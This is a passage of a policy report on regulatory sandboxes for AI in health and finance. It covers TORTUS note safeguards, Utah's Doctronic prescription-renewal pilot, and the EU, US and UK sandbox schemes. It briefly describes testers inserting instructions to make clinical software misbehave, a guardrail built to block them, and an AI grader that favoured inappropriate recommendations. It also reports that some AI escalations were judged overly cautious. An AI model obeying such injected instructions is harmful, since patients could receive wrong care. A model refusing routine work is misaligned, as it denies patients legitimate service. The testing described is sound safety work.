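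TORTUS reran its software in the background on real consultations, with each of two safeguards switched on or off. It split each draft note into short pieces and checked them against the transcript. When the transcript didn't support a piece, a separate AI model judged whether it might change a diagnosis or prescription, or affect care in some other way. For example, one draft recorded that a patient had never been exposed to asbestos at work. Nothing in the transcript supported this, and it could have steered a doctor away from the correct lung diagnosis.

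Of the two safeguards, the Shell removes unsupported statements, and the Context Guardrail blocks typed instructions that would make the software act outside its job. The table gives the share of notes with at least one worrying addition.

| Safeguards switched on | Virtual test | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
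| Both | 10% | 20% |

With both safeguards on, the problem was twice as common in real consultations as in the virtual test. The virtual test also made the Context Guardrail look more useful than it was. Testers had added an instruction to every simulated consultation, sometimes to make the software misbehave, and real doctors rarely type such instructions. In the statistical analysis of 580 real consultations, the Shell clearly helped, but the Context Guardrail had no significant effect. A regulator who had seen only the virtual results would have been too optimistic about the product and would have wrongly credited the Context Guardrail with part of the improvement.

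The 20% figure counts any note with at least one flagged piece, and only 1.3% of the pieces in an average note were flagged. An AI model did the flagging, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes from another product's tests that an AI judge is not enough on its own. The notes were drafts, which doctors must check before saving. Nobody has published how many of the errors doctors caught.

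Still, this is the clearest case so far of a sandbox test measuring a risk that ordinary use had not revealed. The product was already on the market, so the test did not catch the risk early.

### Whether people keep checking

Many AI products rely on a person to catch errors, as the British test of automated debt advice relied on an experienced adviser. Evidence from the Airlock pilot suggests that this protection can weaken. The firm Newton's Tree monitored how staff at two hospital organisations used AI that reads chest X-rays. Readers in Glasgow increasingly agreed with the AI over time, while agreement in Leeds hardly changed.

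The MHRA treats the Glasgow trend as a possible sign of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without properly checking it. The four Glasgow readers were all trainees who worked irregular hours, including night shifts. Three of the four Leeds readers had over ten years' experience, and all four worked normal hours. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of inexperience and tiredness. The results were also interim, and with so few people a single reader could have produced the trend. But the direction of the trend is plausible, and a short test would miss the problem if reviewers start out careful and relax later.

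Participants in the second phase expected the same thing to happen with accurate products, because people stop looking for errors they seldom find. They suggested tracking how long reviewers spend on each output and how much of it they change. Both are easy to log, and a regulator could use them to detect when human review has become a formality.

The second phase also produced a practical idea for keeping a fix in place when a tool is updated. NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its team planned to use the same measures to track the tool's everyday performance and to decide whether an update can go ahead. Under the plan, the team must stop any update that makes the tool invent or omit more than the agreed limits allow. Draft British regulations published in 2026 provide for plans of this kind, but only for products that an outside body has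 to approve, which excludes self-certified products in the lowest risk class, such as TORTUS.

An independent evaluation of the second phase found that participants liked the programme but wanted it to lead to clearer rules. Technical experts thought testing should last 6 to 12 months, but in practice it lasted about five. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page gives 6 October 2026 as the launch date of a third phase, which will focus on monitoring products once they are on sale. On the same day, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

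### The American precertification pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a different approach in 2017. Al-Faruque (2022) explains in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that, under its precertification pilot, the FDA would clear medical software partly based on how much it trusted the company that made it. The approach was attractive because it promised faster clearance. A company may update its software every few weeks, but the FDA's procedures date from a time when most devices were hardware.

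The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 with a final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, after concluding that it could not practically run the scheme under existing law. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had tried to test the idea through De Novo, an existing approval route for new types of device, which turned out not to be the best way. A full version would need new powers from Congress. At least one expert had warned the agency about this early on. The FDA Law Blog complained in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* that the report gave no details of what a new law should contain.

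One useful observation from the pilot was that companies set up to release updates continuously were also quicker to fix problems, said Brendan O'Leary, who then led the FDA's digital health centre, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*. This suggests such companies could act faster once somebody notices a harm, but it is not evidence that the pilot caught one.

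The FDA announced its current pilot, TEMPO, on 5 December 2025. It did not need Congress to act, because the agency is choosing not to enforce some of its own rules. Makers of digital devices for certain chronic conditions can ask to offer them without the usual approval if they collect performance data and share it with the FDA. The devices must be for use in a linked Medicare payment scheme, whose first cohort began in July 2026. The FDA has selected its first participant and is still considering others.

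TEMPO is more like the FCA's no-action letters than like precertification. It could produce better evidence on harm than either, because the FDA will receive data on the devices while real patients use them. But the FDA may also set aside some protections for those patients, including its rules on informed consent and ethics review (Parts 50 and 56 of its regulations), according to Mondaq's *FDA drives digital health forward with pilot program for chronic condition devices*. The linked scheme is only a few months old, so it is too early to judge whether the data will reveal problems in time.

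### What health tests can see

Because clinics record what they do for each patient, the Singapore ministry could build its case against MaNaDr without relying on complaints. Its investigators could compare the length of a call with the resulting notes, prescription and certificate, and could detect a false entry in one record by checking it against another. Financial firms also keep records, often very exact ones, but a record of a payment or a loan seldom shows whether the customer understood it. The Canadian crypto platforms had files full of ticked boxes for people who should not have had accounts.

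A second doctor can read a patient's file and judge whether the first acted properly, because the profession has shared standards for most decisions. In the Airlock pilot, radiologists reviewed 70 summaries of scan reports and objected to some of the recommendations, such as surgery, which a radiologist would not normally suggest. An AI judge scored summaries higher when they contained recommendations, whether or not these were appropriate. Financial regulators can also use expert review, as the FCA did when its supervisors sampled automated investment advice. Expert review is harder to apply to a product with no established standard of good practice.

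Experts are not always right. Octopath, a product in the second phase that examines tissue for cancer, found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. A test that treated the pathologists' counts as correct would have counted those cells as Octopath's mistakes. Medicine often has a further check like staining, but no laboratory test can show whether a loan was suitable.

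Financial harm is easier to detect early because a loss usually appears on a statement within days or weeks. A missed diagnosis may take years to come to light, and some drugs' safety problems emerge only after their trials have ended. Privacy protections make the delay worse, because they can limit the records available for review. TORTUS does not routinely store recordings, transcripts or notes, which protects patients but leaves little to re-examine if a problem emerges later.

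Background tests like the one TORTUS ran avoid some of these difficulties. The firm could process the same consultation with and without a safeguard, so differences between patients did not distort the result, and no patient was at risk. Upstart's comparison of its lending model with a conventional one was similar. But neither method shows how people change their behaviour once the output matters, and the problem at MaNaDr was a change of this kind. Detecting such changes requires live tests, such as Utah's supervised tests of AI that renews prescriptions.

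## Utah's supervised tests of AI that renews prescriptions

Since December 2025, the start-up Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions in Utah under a contract with the state. A patient answers the software's questions, pays $4 and can get up to 90 more days of a medicine that a doctor has already prescribed. This is the closest precedent for a live test of AI agents, because a regulator let a company's software take an action with real consequences. The published results are fairly good evidence that the software makes decisions much as doctors do, but poor evidence on whether it harms patients.

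### What the state agreed to

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, a signed contract, dated 23 and 24 October 2025. Its parties are the office, Doctronic and the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's licensing laws for doctors and other professions. The contract lasted 12 months from signing, but the service did not go live until December, more than a month into the term, according to Deseret News (2026).

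Most of the relief works like a no-action letter. The division promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a renewal. It makes a similar promise to any doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no contact with the patient. The software may also follow an approved set of questions instead of carrying out some of a telemedicine provider's duties, and Doctronic does not have to give patients a medical record of the renewal.

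Under the Doctronic contract, the division has agreed not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against the named doctors, though a patient could still sue. This agreement is in tension with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and states that licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged.

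All other laws still apply, including those on privacy and cybersecurity, and the contract does not limit patients' legal remedies. Doctronic must cover any claims against the office or the division that arise from the pilot. It may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even if the data is anonymized. It also needs written permission to mention the contract in its publicity. This requirement guards against the false impression of official approval that Payactiv created when it was in an American sandbox.

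Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

Before the software discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that it is AI, who runs it, how the company will use the patient's data and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this before continuing. Each month the company reports how many renewals the software accepted and refused, how many of these decisions doctors reviewed and how often the doctors agreed with the software. The report also includes a random sample of anonymised cases, any complaints and any harm to health that the company becomes aware of. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the test.

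If Doctronic breaches its obligations, the office can demand a plan to correct the breach, and can cancel the contract if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the contract at any time and for any reason, and the company's protection then ends.

### From full review to a sample

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks that the names match, then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. If everything fits its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system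 and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Schedule B of the contract sets out how doctors' supervision loosens over three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

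Accounts of these numbers differ, partly because the office changed them. The signed contract sets the initial threshold at 250 patients overall. According to its FAQ, the office later amended this to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines. The office has also cut the contract's list of 192 drugs to 190 by removing butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

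The new threshold is a clear improvement because, under the old one, 250 patients who all wanted cholesterol tablets could have allowed the software to start renewing blood thinners on its own. The list sorts the drugs into nine classes, so if these are the groups, doctors would have to check 2,250 prescriptions before all nine moved to phase two. But even 250 cases without a problem in a group could not rule out a harm that affects one patient in a hundred.

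Schedule B has two other weaknesses. It lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no score the software must reach, so the office uses its own judgement to decide whether the pilot moves to the next phase. It also schedules a review of patients' health outcomes only once a year, in phase three, which the pilot might not reach in a 12-month term.

### Results from the first five months

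In May 2026, when doctors still had to approve every renewal, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the rest, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

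The software escalated the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Reasons included complications and the need for new laboratory tests, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the others overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more renewals. If it does, the results from phase one will apply only to an earlier, more cautious version.

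The coverage mentions a small sample but doesn't give the number of cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites later figures that journalists obtained from the state, which show 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If only those renewals count towards the new threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it by the end of September.

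Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is also only about a quarter, far below the 72% in the earlier results. Perhaps many patients gave up or failed the identity check before the software made a recommendation, in which case the two percentages are shares of different totals. Independent reviewers of the pilot should find out whether this explains the gap.

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had questioned the software's recommendation. This second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor who also checked the cases the first approved would probably have questioned some of them. The 91% figure doesn't have this problem.

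### Why agreement is not a harm rate

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in a high score. But independent doctors would not fully solve the problem, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient had recently developed kidney disease and did not mention it, the software could approve the usual dose, and the doctor, seeing the same answers, could approve it too. The case would then count as agreement. Reviewers may also become less careful over time, as the trainees in Glasgow may have done with AI that reads X-rays.

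The agreement rate also doesn't show how serious the disagreements were, and a doctor might object to a renewal that would have done the patient no harm. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported Doctronic's own analysis of the disagreements, which rated the risks between none and "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more useful than the agreement rate because a mistake with a vitamin matters much less than one with a blood thinner.

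Estimating a harm rate requires finding out what happened to the patients. The contract requires Doctronic to report harm that it learns about, but not to look for it. A patient who faints because a blood pressure drug has become too strong will probably see a local doctor, who has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The office reported that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Singapore's health ministry could say much the same about its telemedicine sandbox when it closed. Calling every patient after a month to ask about new symptoms and hospital visits would cost little at this scale and be much more informative.

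Outside security testers also found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office replied that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and blocked the unauthorised supply of controlled substances. This reply was reasonable while a doctor approved every renewal, but it will need more support in phase two because the assurance about typical users does not cover people who deliberately misuse the system.

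### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the division that signed the contract, but its members learned of the pilot only after it went live. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, they argued that the state should have consulted them first and were concerned for patients' safety. They also objected to letting the software authorise renewals without clinical oversight.

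The American College of Physicians, a professional body, argued in a letter to the board's chair that even a routine renewal may be when a doctor notices that a disease is getting worse or that a drug is causing problems. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also backed the call for suspension.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the office and the division pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. They invited the board to review the data and help assess future proposals.

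I think the state was right not to suspend phase one, because doing so would have protected few patients and ended the collection of evidence. But the reply does not resolve the board's main objection, which was to software acting alone. Having a doctor approve every renewal in phase one does not justify later phases without that approval. The board's complaint about consultation was also fair, and the office has since set up a working group with the board.

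### Problems that the office fixed during the test

Two weeks after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed the pilot's terms in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). One problem was that the software had a record of which medicines a patient had collected, but not the patient's full health record, so it would lack recent kidney test results, for example, or a note from a specialist who had decided to stop the drug.

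The office considered requiring patients to either share their full record or book a free video appointment. It decided against this because many of the people the pilot might help most have no regular doctor. By one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah don't have one. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other, and ask those who declined both why. It also argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record. A Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill based on what is on file at the pharmacy.

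That comparison is fair up to a point, but the office conceded that records matter most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot treats. Its reasoning about the drugs is also inconsistent. It played down the need for records partly because the list excluded medicines that require routine lab monitoring, but later in the same memo it proposed that Doctronic have current lab results on file before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, all of which can cause bleeding. It also proposed that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test.

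Doctronic's terms of service plainly conflicted with the state's promise that patients would keep their legal remedies. They said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It also proposed removing flecainide, which has since happened.

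These corrections came while doctors were still checking every renewal, which is when a regulator would want to make them. But, as with the house-sale guarantee in Britain, they resulted mostly from careful reading and owed little to the live test. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised the concerns about particular drugs in public, and anyone could have read the terms of service before launch.

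### After the first 12 months

The state started an independent evaluation of the pilot, which was also meant to check Doctronic's reported data. The office's FAQ gives no findings from it. The contract's term ended in October 2026, and according to the FAQ, any continuation would need a new decision. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on 1 December. This implies that the office granted an extension, but the article mentions neither an extension nor any evidence that might have justified one.

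Utah had meanwhile expanded the programme. A pilot with Legion Health covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. In October 2026 the state added three more pilots, for refills, care plans in pelvic floor therapy, and acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, is the first in the programme to prescribe a drug that the patient has not had before. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that it starts at $4.99 a month.

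A new prescription is usually a harder decision than a renewal because it requires a diagnosis, so Utah compensated by choosing a low-risk use. Nolla's software may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and only to adults whose acne is not severe. It must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla's parent company (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) and the FAQ set much tighter terms than Doctronic first received.

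| Term | Doctronic, as signed in 2025 | Nolla, approved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the 12 months | On signing | When customers can use the service |
| Review before a prescription goes out | One doctor | Two independent doctors |
| Score needed for lighter review | None stated | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety exclusions, over hundreds of cases |
| Final level of review | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
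| Liability disclaimers | Not addressed | Banned for physical, medical or legal harm; state reviews terms before launch |
| Severe harm to a patient | Company reports harm it learns about | Report within 24 hours; doctors review every prescription again |

The office learned from the first contract, but the 95% requirement still needs a precise definition. Doctronic would fail if only the first doctor's verdict counted (91%) and pass if approval from either doctor were enough (97%).

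On 24 November, the office also published a draft law on clinical AI, which it describes as "not set in stone". The draft would let software act before a clinician reviews its decision only under a sandbox agreement, which could not waive liability for malpractice. The company controlling the software would be liable for malpractice in the same way as a health care provider. The draft's definition of "meaningful review" excludes checks on a sample of decisions and checks made after a decision has reached the patient. Under that definition, patients in phases two and three of Doctronic's pilot would not receive meaningful review.

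### The pilot against the four conditions

In phase one, a mistaken approval can hurt a patient only if the reviewing doctor misses the mistake too. This protects patients well, but it means the safety record so far reflects the combined performance of the software and the doctors. Regulators won't see how the software performs alone until phase two, and even then, a rare harm may not appear in so few completed renewals.

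The pilot is weakest at detecting harm. The state has a good system for detecting when the software and doctors disagree, but almost no way to detect when a patient becomes ill at home. The auditors and the 24-hour rule in the newer pilots will help with harms that somebody reports, but finding unreported harms will require following up with patients.

Utah has done best at acting early. Within a year, it changed the threshold, removed two drugs and challenged the terms of service. It could act quickly because it had the right to cancel the contract. It was less cautious about the programme as a whole, since it approved new firms without publishing an independent check on the first one.

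It is unknown whether the fixes will last. Doctronic must report and submit to review under a temporary contract, and those duties would end with the contract unless a law replaced them. The draft law would preserve some protections, but under it software that acts first could never leave the sandbox, so Doctronic would have no ordinary licence to move on to. Utah can impose such terms because prescribing without a licence is illegal, so Doctronic needed the state's agreement to operate.

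## Deciding whether a platform can be brought into a sandbox

A regulator can design a good sandbox and find no firm willing to join it. Doctronic needed Utah's agreement, but a start-up whose agents negotiate the price of second-hand prams may not need anyone's permission to open. If it doesn't, it has little reason to accept a limit on its customers or file monthly reports. A regulator should find out whether a platform needs permission to operate before drafting conditions for it.

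### Four questions about a platform

The assessment starts with the rule that stands in the start-up's way. The firm should be able to name it, because a waiver applies to a named rule. A waiver will not remove the obstacle if it is a bank that refuses the firm an account or an investor who wants reassurance.

The next question is which authority can relax the rule. An authority can usually set aside only rules that it makes or enforces itself, so the FCA cannot waive national law and Utah cannot waive federal law. A digital ministry may want to test agents but have no power over the payment rule that keeps them off the market.

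The regulator then needs to know what the firm can lawfully do outside the sandbox. The firm might launch without the troublesome feature, work through a licensed partner, open in another country first, or launch as planned. It will join only if the sandbox is better for it than the best of these options, so a regulator that overlooks one will probably ask for more than the firm will accept.

Finally, other regulators may have to agree. An agent that pays bills from a user's inbox handles both money and personal data, and a promise from the financial regulator does not bind the data protection authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, requires the authority running an AI sandbox to involve the data protection authority and any other regulator whose field the product touches. Each supervises its own part. This closes gaps, but every extra regulator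 can slow a test down, as the cross-border trial in finance showed.

The table gives typical answers for a start-up in Britain or the EU.

| Question | Payment platform | Commerce platform | Social platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule is in the way? | Need for a licence to make payments from customers' accounts | Usually none before launch | Usually none before launch |
| Who can relax it? | Financial regulator, within limits | No licence to relax; consumer rights stay | No licence to relax; privacy rights stay |
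| What can the firm do outside? | Work through a licensed partner | Launch to everyone | Launch to everyone |
| Who else must agree? | Data protection authority | Data protection authority; financial regulator if the platform holds money | Data protection and online safety authorities |
| How strong is the regulator's hold? | Strong, unless partners are easy to find | Weak | Weak until the platform is very large |

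### Where a regulator's hold comes from

A sandbox can keep a firm to its conditions only if launching without permission is unlawful, or risky enough that the firm would make concessions to avoid the risk. Canadian crypto platforms accepted purchase caps because they needed the regulators' permission to operate. Upstart could lend without its no-action letter, so it asked to be released when the reviews became inconvenient. Regulators should expect firms that have little need for permission to leave when the test becomes a burden.

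A platform that faces legal risk rather than a ban can still be brought into a sandbox, but only if the regulator can reduce that risk. Suppose a commerce platform worries that users will refuse to pay for things their agents bought by mistake. A no-action letter would not help much, because a court would decide the dispute between the user and the seller. The same letter would be valuable to a platform that feared a fine from the regulator.

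The AI Act has a wide scope, but this does not guarantee regulators strong control over the platforms it covers. Under the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains that calling a product a "beta" does not take it outside the Act, because supplying a system free of charge can still count as putting it on the market. The Act's exemption for research before launch also does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

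But the Act's demanding pre-launch checks apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that pays bills, shops or arranges dinners would usually fall outside the high-risk categories. Its provider has some duties under the Act, including telling people they are dealing with AI, but does not need an authority's approval to launch it.

### The firms that never apply

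Voluntary entry gives the regulator an unrepresentative group of firms. Firms that already comply with the law gain little from a sandbox beyond a credential, and those that believe no law covers them would rather not ask the regulator, who might disagree. The applicants are therefore likely to be firms that need a licence and careful firms that want to be recognised as such.

Ahern identifies three more reasons for firms to stay away from the AI Act's sandboxes. Firms may worry about showing confidential information to an authority. The sandbox cannot relax the rules for them. And finishing it does not give them a presumption of conformity, under which authorities treat a product as meeting the Act's requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

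Voluntary entry can bias the evidence a sandbox produces. Suppose 20 start-ups run shopping agents, and at four of them the agents reveal users' maximum budgets to sellers. Those four have the most to lose from a case officer reading their logs, so they stay out. Five of the other 16 join, their agents keep budgets private, and the regulator concludes that shopping agents can be trusted to do so. Testing the same five firms for another year would make the regulator more confident in that wrong conclusion.

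A regulator can partly correct for this by testing platforms outside the sandbox. In the example, its staff could open ordinary accounts on the 15 platforms that stayed out, give each agent a budget and see whether the sellers' offers rise to match it. The platforms wouldn't need to cooperate, but staff would see only what a customer can see.

### Whether guidance attracts firms anyway

Supporters of voluntary sandboxes can reply that firms will accept supervision to find out what the law requires. The European Blockchain Sandbox, which arranges confidential talks between firms and regulators, provides some evidence for this. It held 20 cross-border dialogues a year from 2023 to 2026, according to Leaders League's *Bird & Bird, OXYGY and the European Commission publish final Best Practice*. Some of the products combined blockchain with AI, and the talks covered data protection, cybersecurity,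 financial rules and the AI Act. But the source is an announcement of the organisers' own report, and exactly 20 dialogues a year suggests a fixed number of places. The figure shows that the scheme could fill those places, but not how many firms wanted one or how risky their products were.

Spain's AI sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and 40 firms applied for the pilot of Britain's AI Airlock, although it did not exempt them from any rules. Both groups make products that face strict legal requirements before or soon after sale, so early advice can save them money. A shopping platform that faces no such requirements has less need for that advice.

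Firms also apply to sandboxes for money and reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) repeats the figure that firms which completed a test in the FCA's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Most of that gap probably reflects which firms the FCA admitted and which of them finished, since the more careful comparison by Cornelli and colleagues estimated that entry increased investment by 15%. Even a 15% increase is a reason to apply, though a stronger one for a firm seeking investors than for a large company adding agents to an app that millions of people already use.

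Ahern also feared that firms would skip sandboxes and follow technical standards instead, because approved European standards do bring a presumption of conformity. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and that the bodies writing the rest had missed two deadlines. Until the others are published, a firm with a high-risk product has few better ways than a sandbox to get answers about compliance.

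Guidance therefore seems to attract firms that expect to be regulated. A regulator can enlarge that group by announcing future rules. Singapore's telemedicine firms, for example, entered a sandbox before they needed a licence, when the health ministry was already planning to require one. The same approach could work for commerce and social platforms if the government really intends to regulate them and the firms believe it will.

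### What the AI Act's sandboxes offer

Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. The original deadline was August 2026. Only one of the 27 countries had a sandbox running in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

Spain had the only operational sandbox in Ahern's August 2025 count, which Marcelin (2026) cites in *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Five other countries were building one, four had said they would and 16 had announced nothing. The count depends a little on how "operational" is defined, since the Future of Life Institute had already described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, report piloting their testing software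 ahead of the deadline with a real participant and authority. The pilot contributed to an official exit report.

The sandboxes are supposed to help firms understand the rules, but they open before most of those rules take effect. The requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Commission's detailed rules for running the sandboxes are also late. The Commission published a draft in December 2025, and Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues still called it a draft in October 2026.

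Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether an authority may relax the Act's requirements during a test. Ahern concludes that it cannot. Buscemi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it could grant temporary exceptions, for example from duties to keep documents or logs, if nobody's fundamental rights were at risk, though they called their reading of the law provisional. Ahern's reading fits the Act better, because the Act requires authorities to use the discretion that existing law gives them and adds no general power to waive requirements. A start-up should therefore not plan a test that depends on such an exception.

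The main benefit of joining a sandbox is protection from fines. An authority may not fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if the participant keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Under Article 57(12), the same protection covers other laws if the authorities responsible for them took part in the supervision and gave guidance. A payment platform therefore has good reason to want the financial and data protection regulators involved, even though they will ask more questions.

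The firm remains liable for damage it causes to others, so if an agent in a test pays a forged bill, the account holder can still sue. This protects customers better than an FCA waiver, which might weaken such a claim.

A participant can also reuse personal data that it collected for another purpose, but only for a project in the public interest and under strict conditions on security and deletion. A tool that detects disease might qualify, but an agent that arranges dinners almost certainly would not.

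A firm can join an AI Act sandbox without testing anything. Some firms receive only legal advice, while others also run technical tests. The sandbox plan can include a test in real-world conditions, but it doesn't have to. A regulator that wants to find unforeseen harm should make sure the plan includes one, because otherwise a platform could receive an official exit report that covers only its paperwork.

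In July the EU also allowed its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable AI models, to open its own sandbox. The sandbox is for systems that the AI Office supervises, which are mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model and those that are part of a very large online platform. Start-ups and other smaller firms have priority, but most start-ups build their agents on another company's model, so the priority will help few of them. The others will have to apply to a national sandbox, and Marcelin warns that some providers may look for the least strict one.

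### The Council's recommendation

The recommendation that EU governments agreed on 4 December 2026 goes further than the AI Act by accepting that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements. According to The Brussels Times, it calls for countries to set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable and how a product reaches the market after the test. It also encourages cross-border sandboxes, with written agreements on which authority is responsible for what.

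The guidance on collecting and analysing results and on evaluating the sandboxes themselves may be the most useful part for catching harm. Financial regulators mostly failed to do this. If several countries measured complaints and losses in the same way, they could pool the results of small tests that reveal little individually.

When the Commission proposed the recommendation in September, it described a framework for "areas not yet covered by EU legislation", as quoted in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026). It is unclear whether payments count as covered because EU law regulates them, or only if EU law already provides a sandbox for them. In either case, a recommendation cannot give a national authority the power to waive an EU rule. Divissenko calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That could happen if countries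 use test results to argue for changing rules, but it would take years.

### American and British plans

The US administration's AI Action Plan supports AI sandboxes nationwide, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. States have moved faster than Congress.

Texas has a programme similar to Utah's, under an AI law that took effect in January 2026. A participant can test for up to 36 months, and the state may not punish it for breaking a rule the programme has waived. The law's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm, still apply.

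Delaware is the only one of the three to have planned a sandbox specifically for agents. In July 2025 its governor signed a resolution directing the state's AI commission to work with the secretary of state to design one for "agentic AI". Delaware has an interest because so many American companies are legally based there, but a company's legal home does not determine which rules protect its customers. If a Delaware company's agent pays a bill for someone in Ohio, Delaware cannot waive Ohio's rules.

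The British government proposed an "AI Growth Lab" in October 2025. It would let regulators or the government temporarily adjust rules in several sectors at once, beginning with areas such as health care, transport and professional services. This could suit an agent overseen by more than one regulator. However, the proposal ruled out changes to protections for consumers, safety, fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property. These limits are sensible, but they would leave the Lab with little to offer a shopping platform whose main legal difficulty is consumer law.

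| Scheme | Status | What it can relax | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | In law; due by 2 August 2027 | No general waiver; protection from fines | Firm liable for damage |
| EU Council recommendation | Agreed 4 December 2026 | What national law allows | Not binding |
| US SANDBOX Act | Bill, introduced September 2025 | Federal rules | Does not waive state law |
| Utah | In operation | State rules, if the enforcing agency agrees | Federal law stays |
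| Texas | In force since January 2026 | State rules, for up to 36 months | Federal law and the Texas AI law's own bans stay |
| Delaware | Planned since July 2025 | State rules, if the final design allows | Limited to agentic AI |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Proposed October 2025 | Rules in several sectors | Consumer protection and other basic rights stay |

None of these schemes alone could authorise a payment platform to operate across the United States. The platform would need state licences to move money and would have to follow federal rules on electronic payments.

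### The dispute over the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House's science and technology office for relief from a federal rule that is holding up an AI product. The agency responsible for the rule would assess the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal on appeal. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten.

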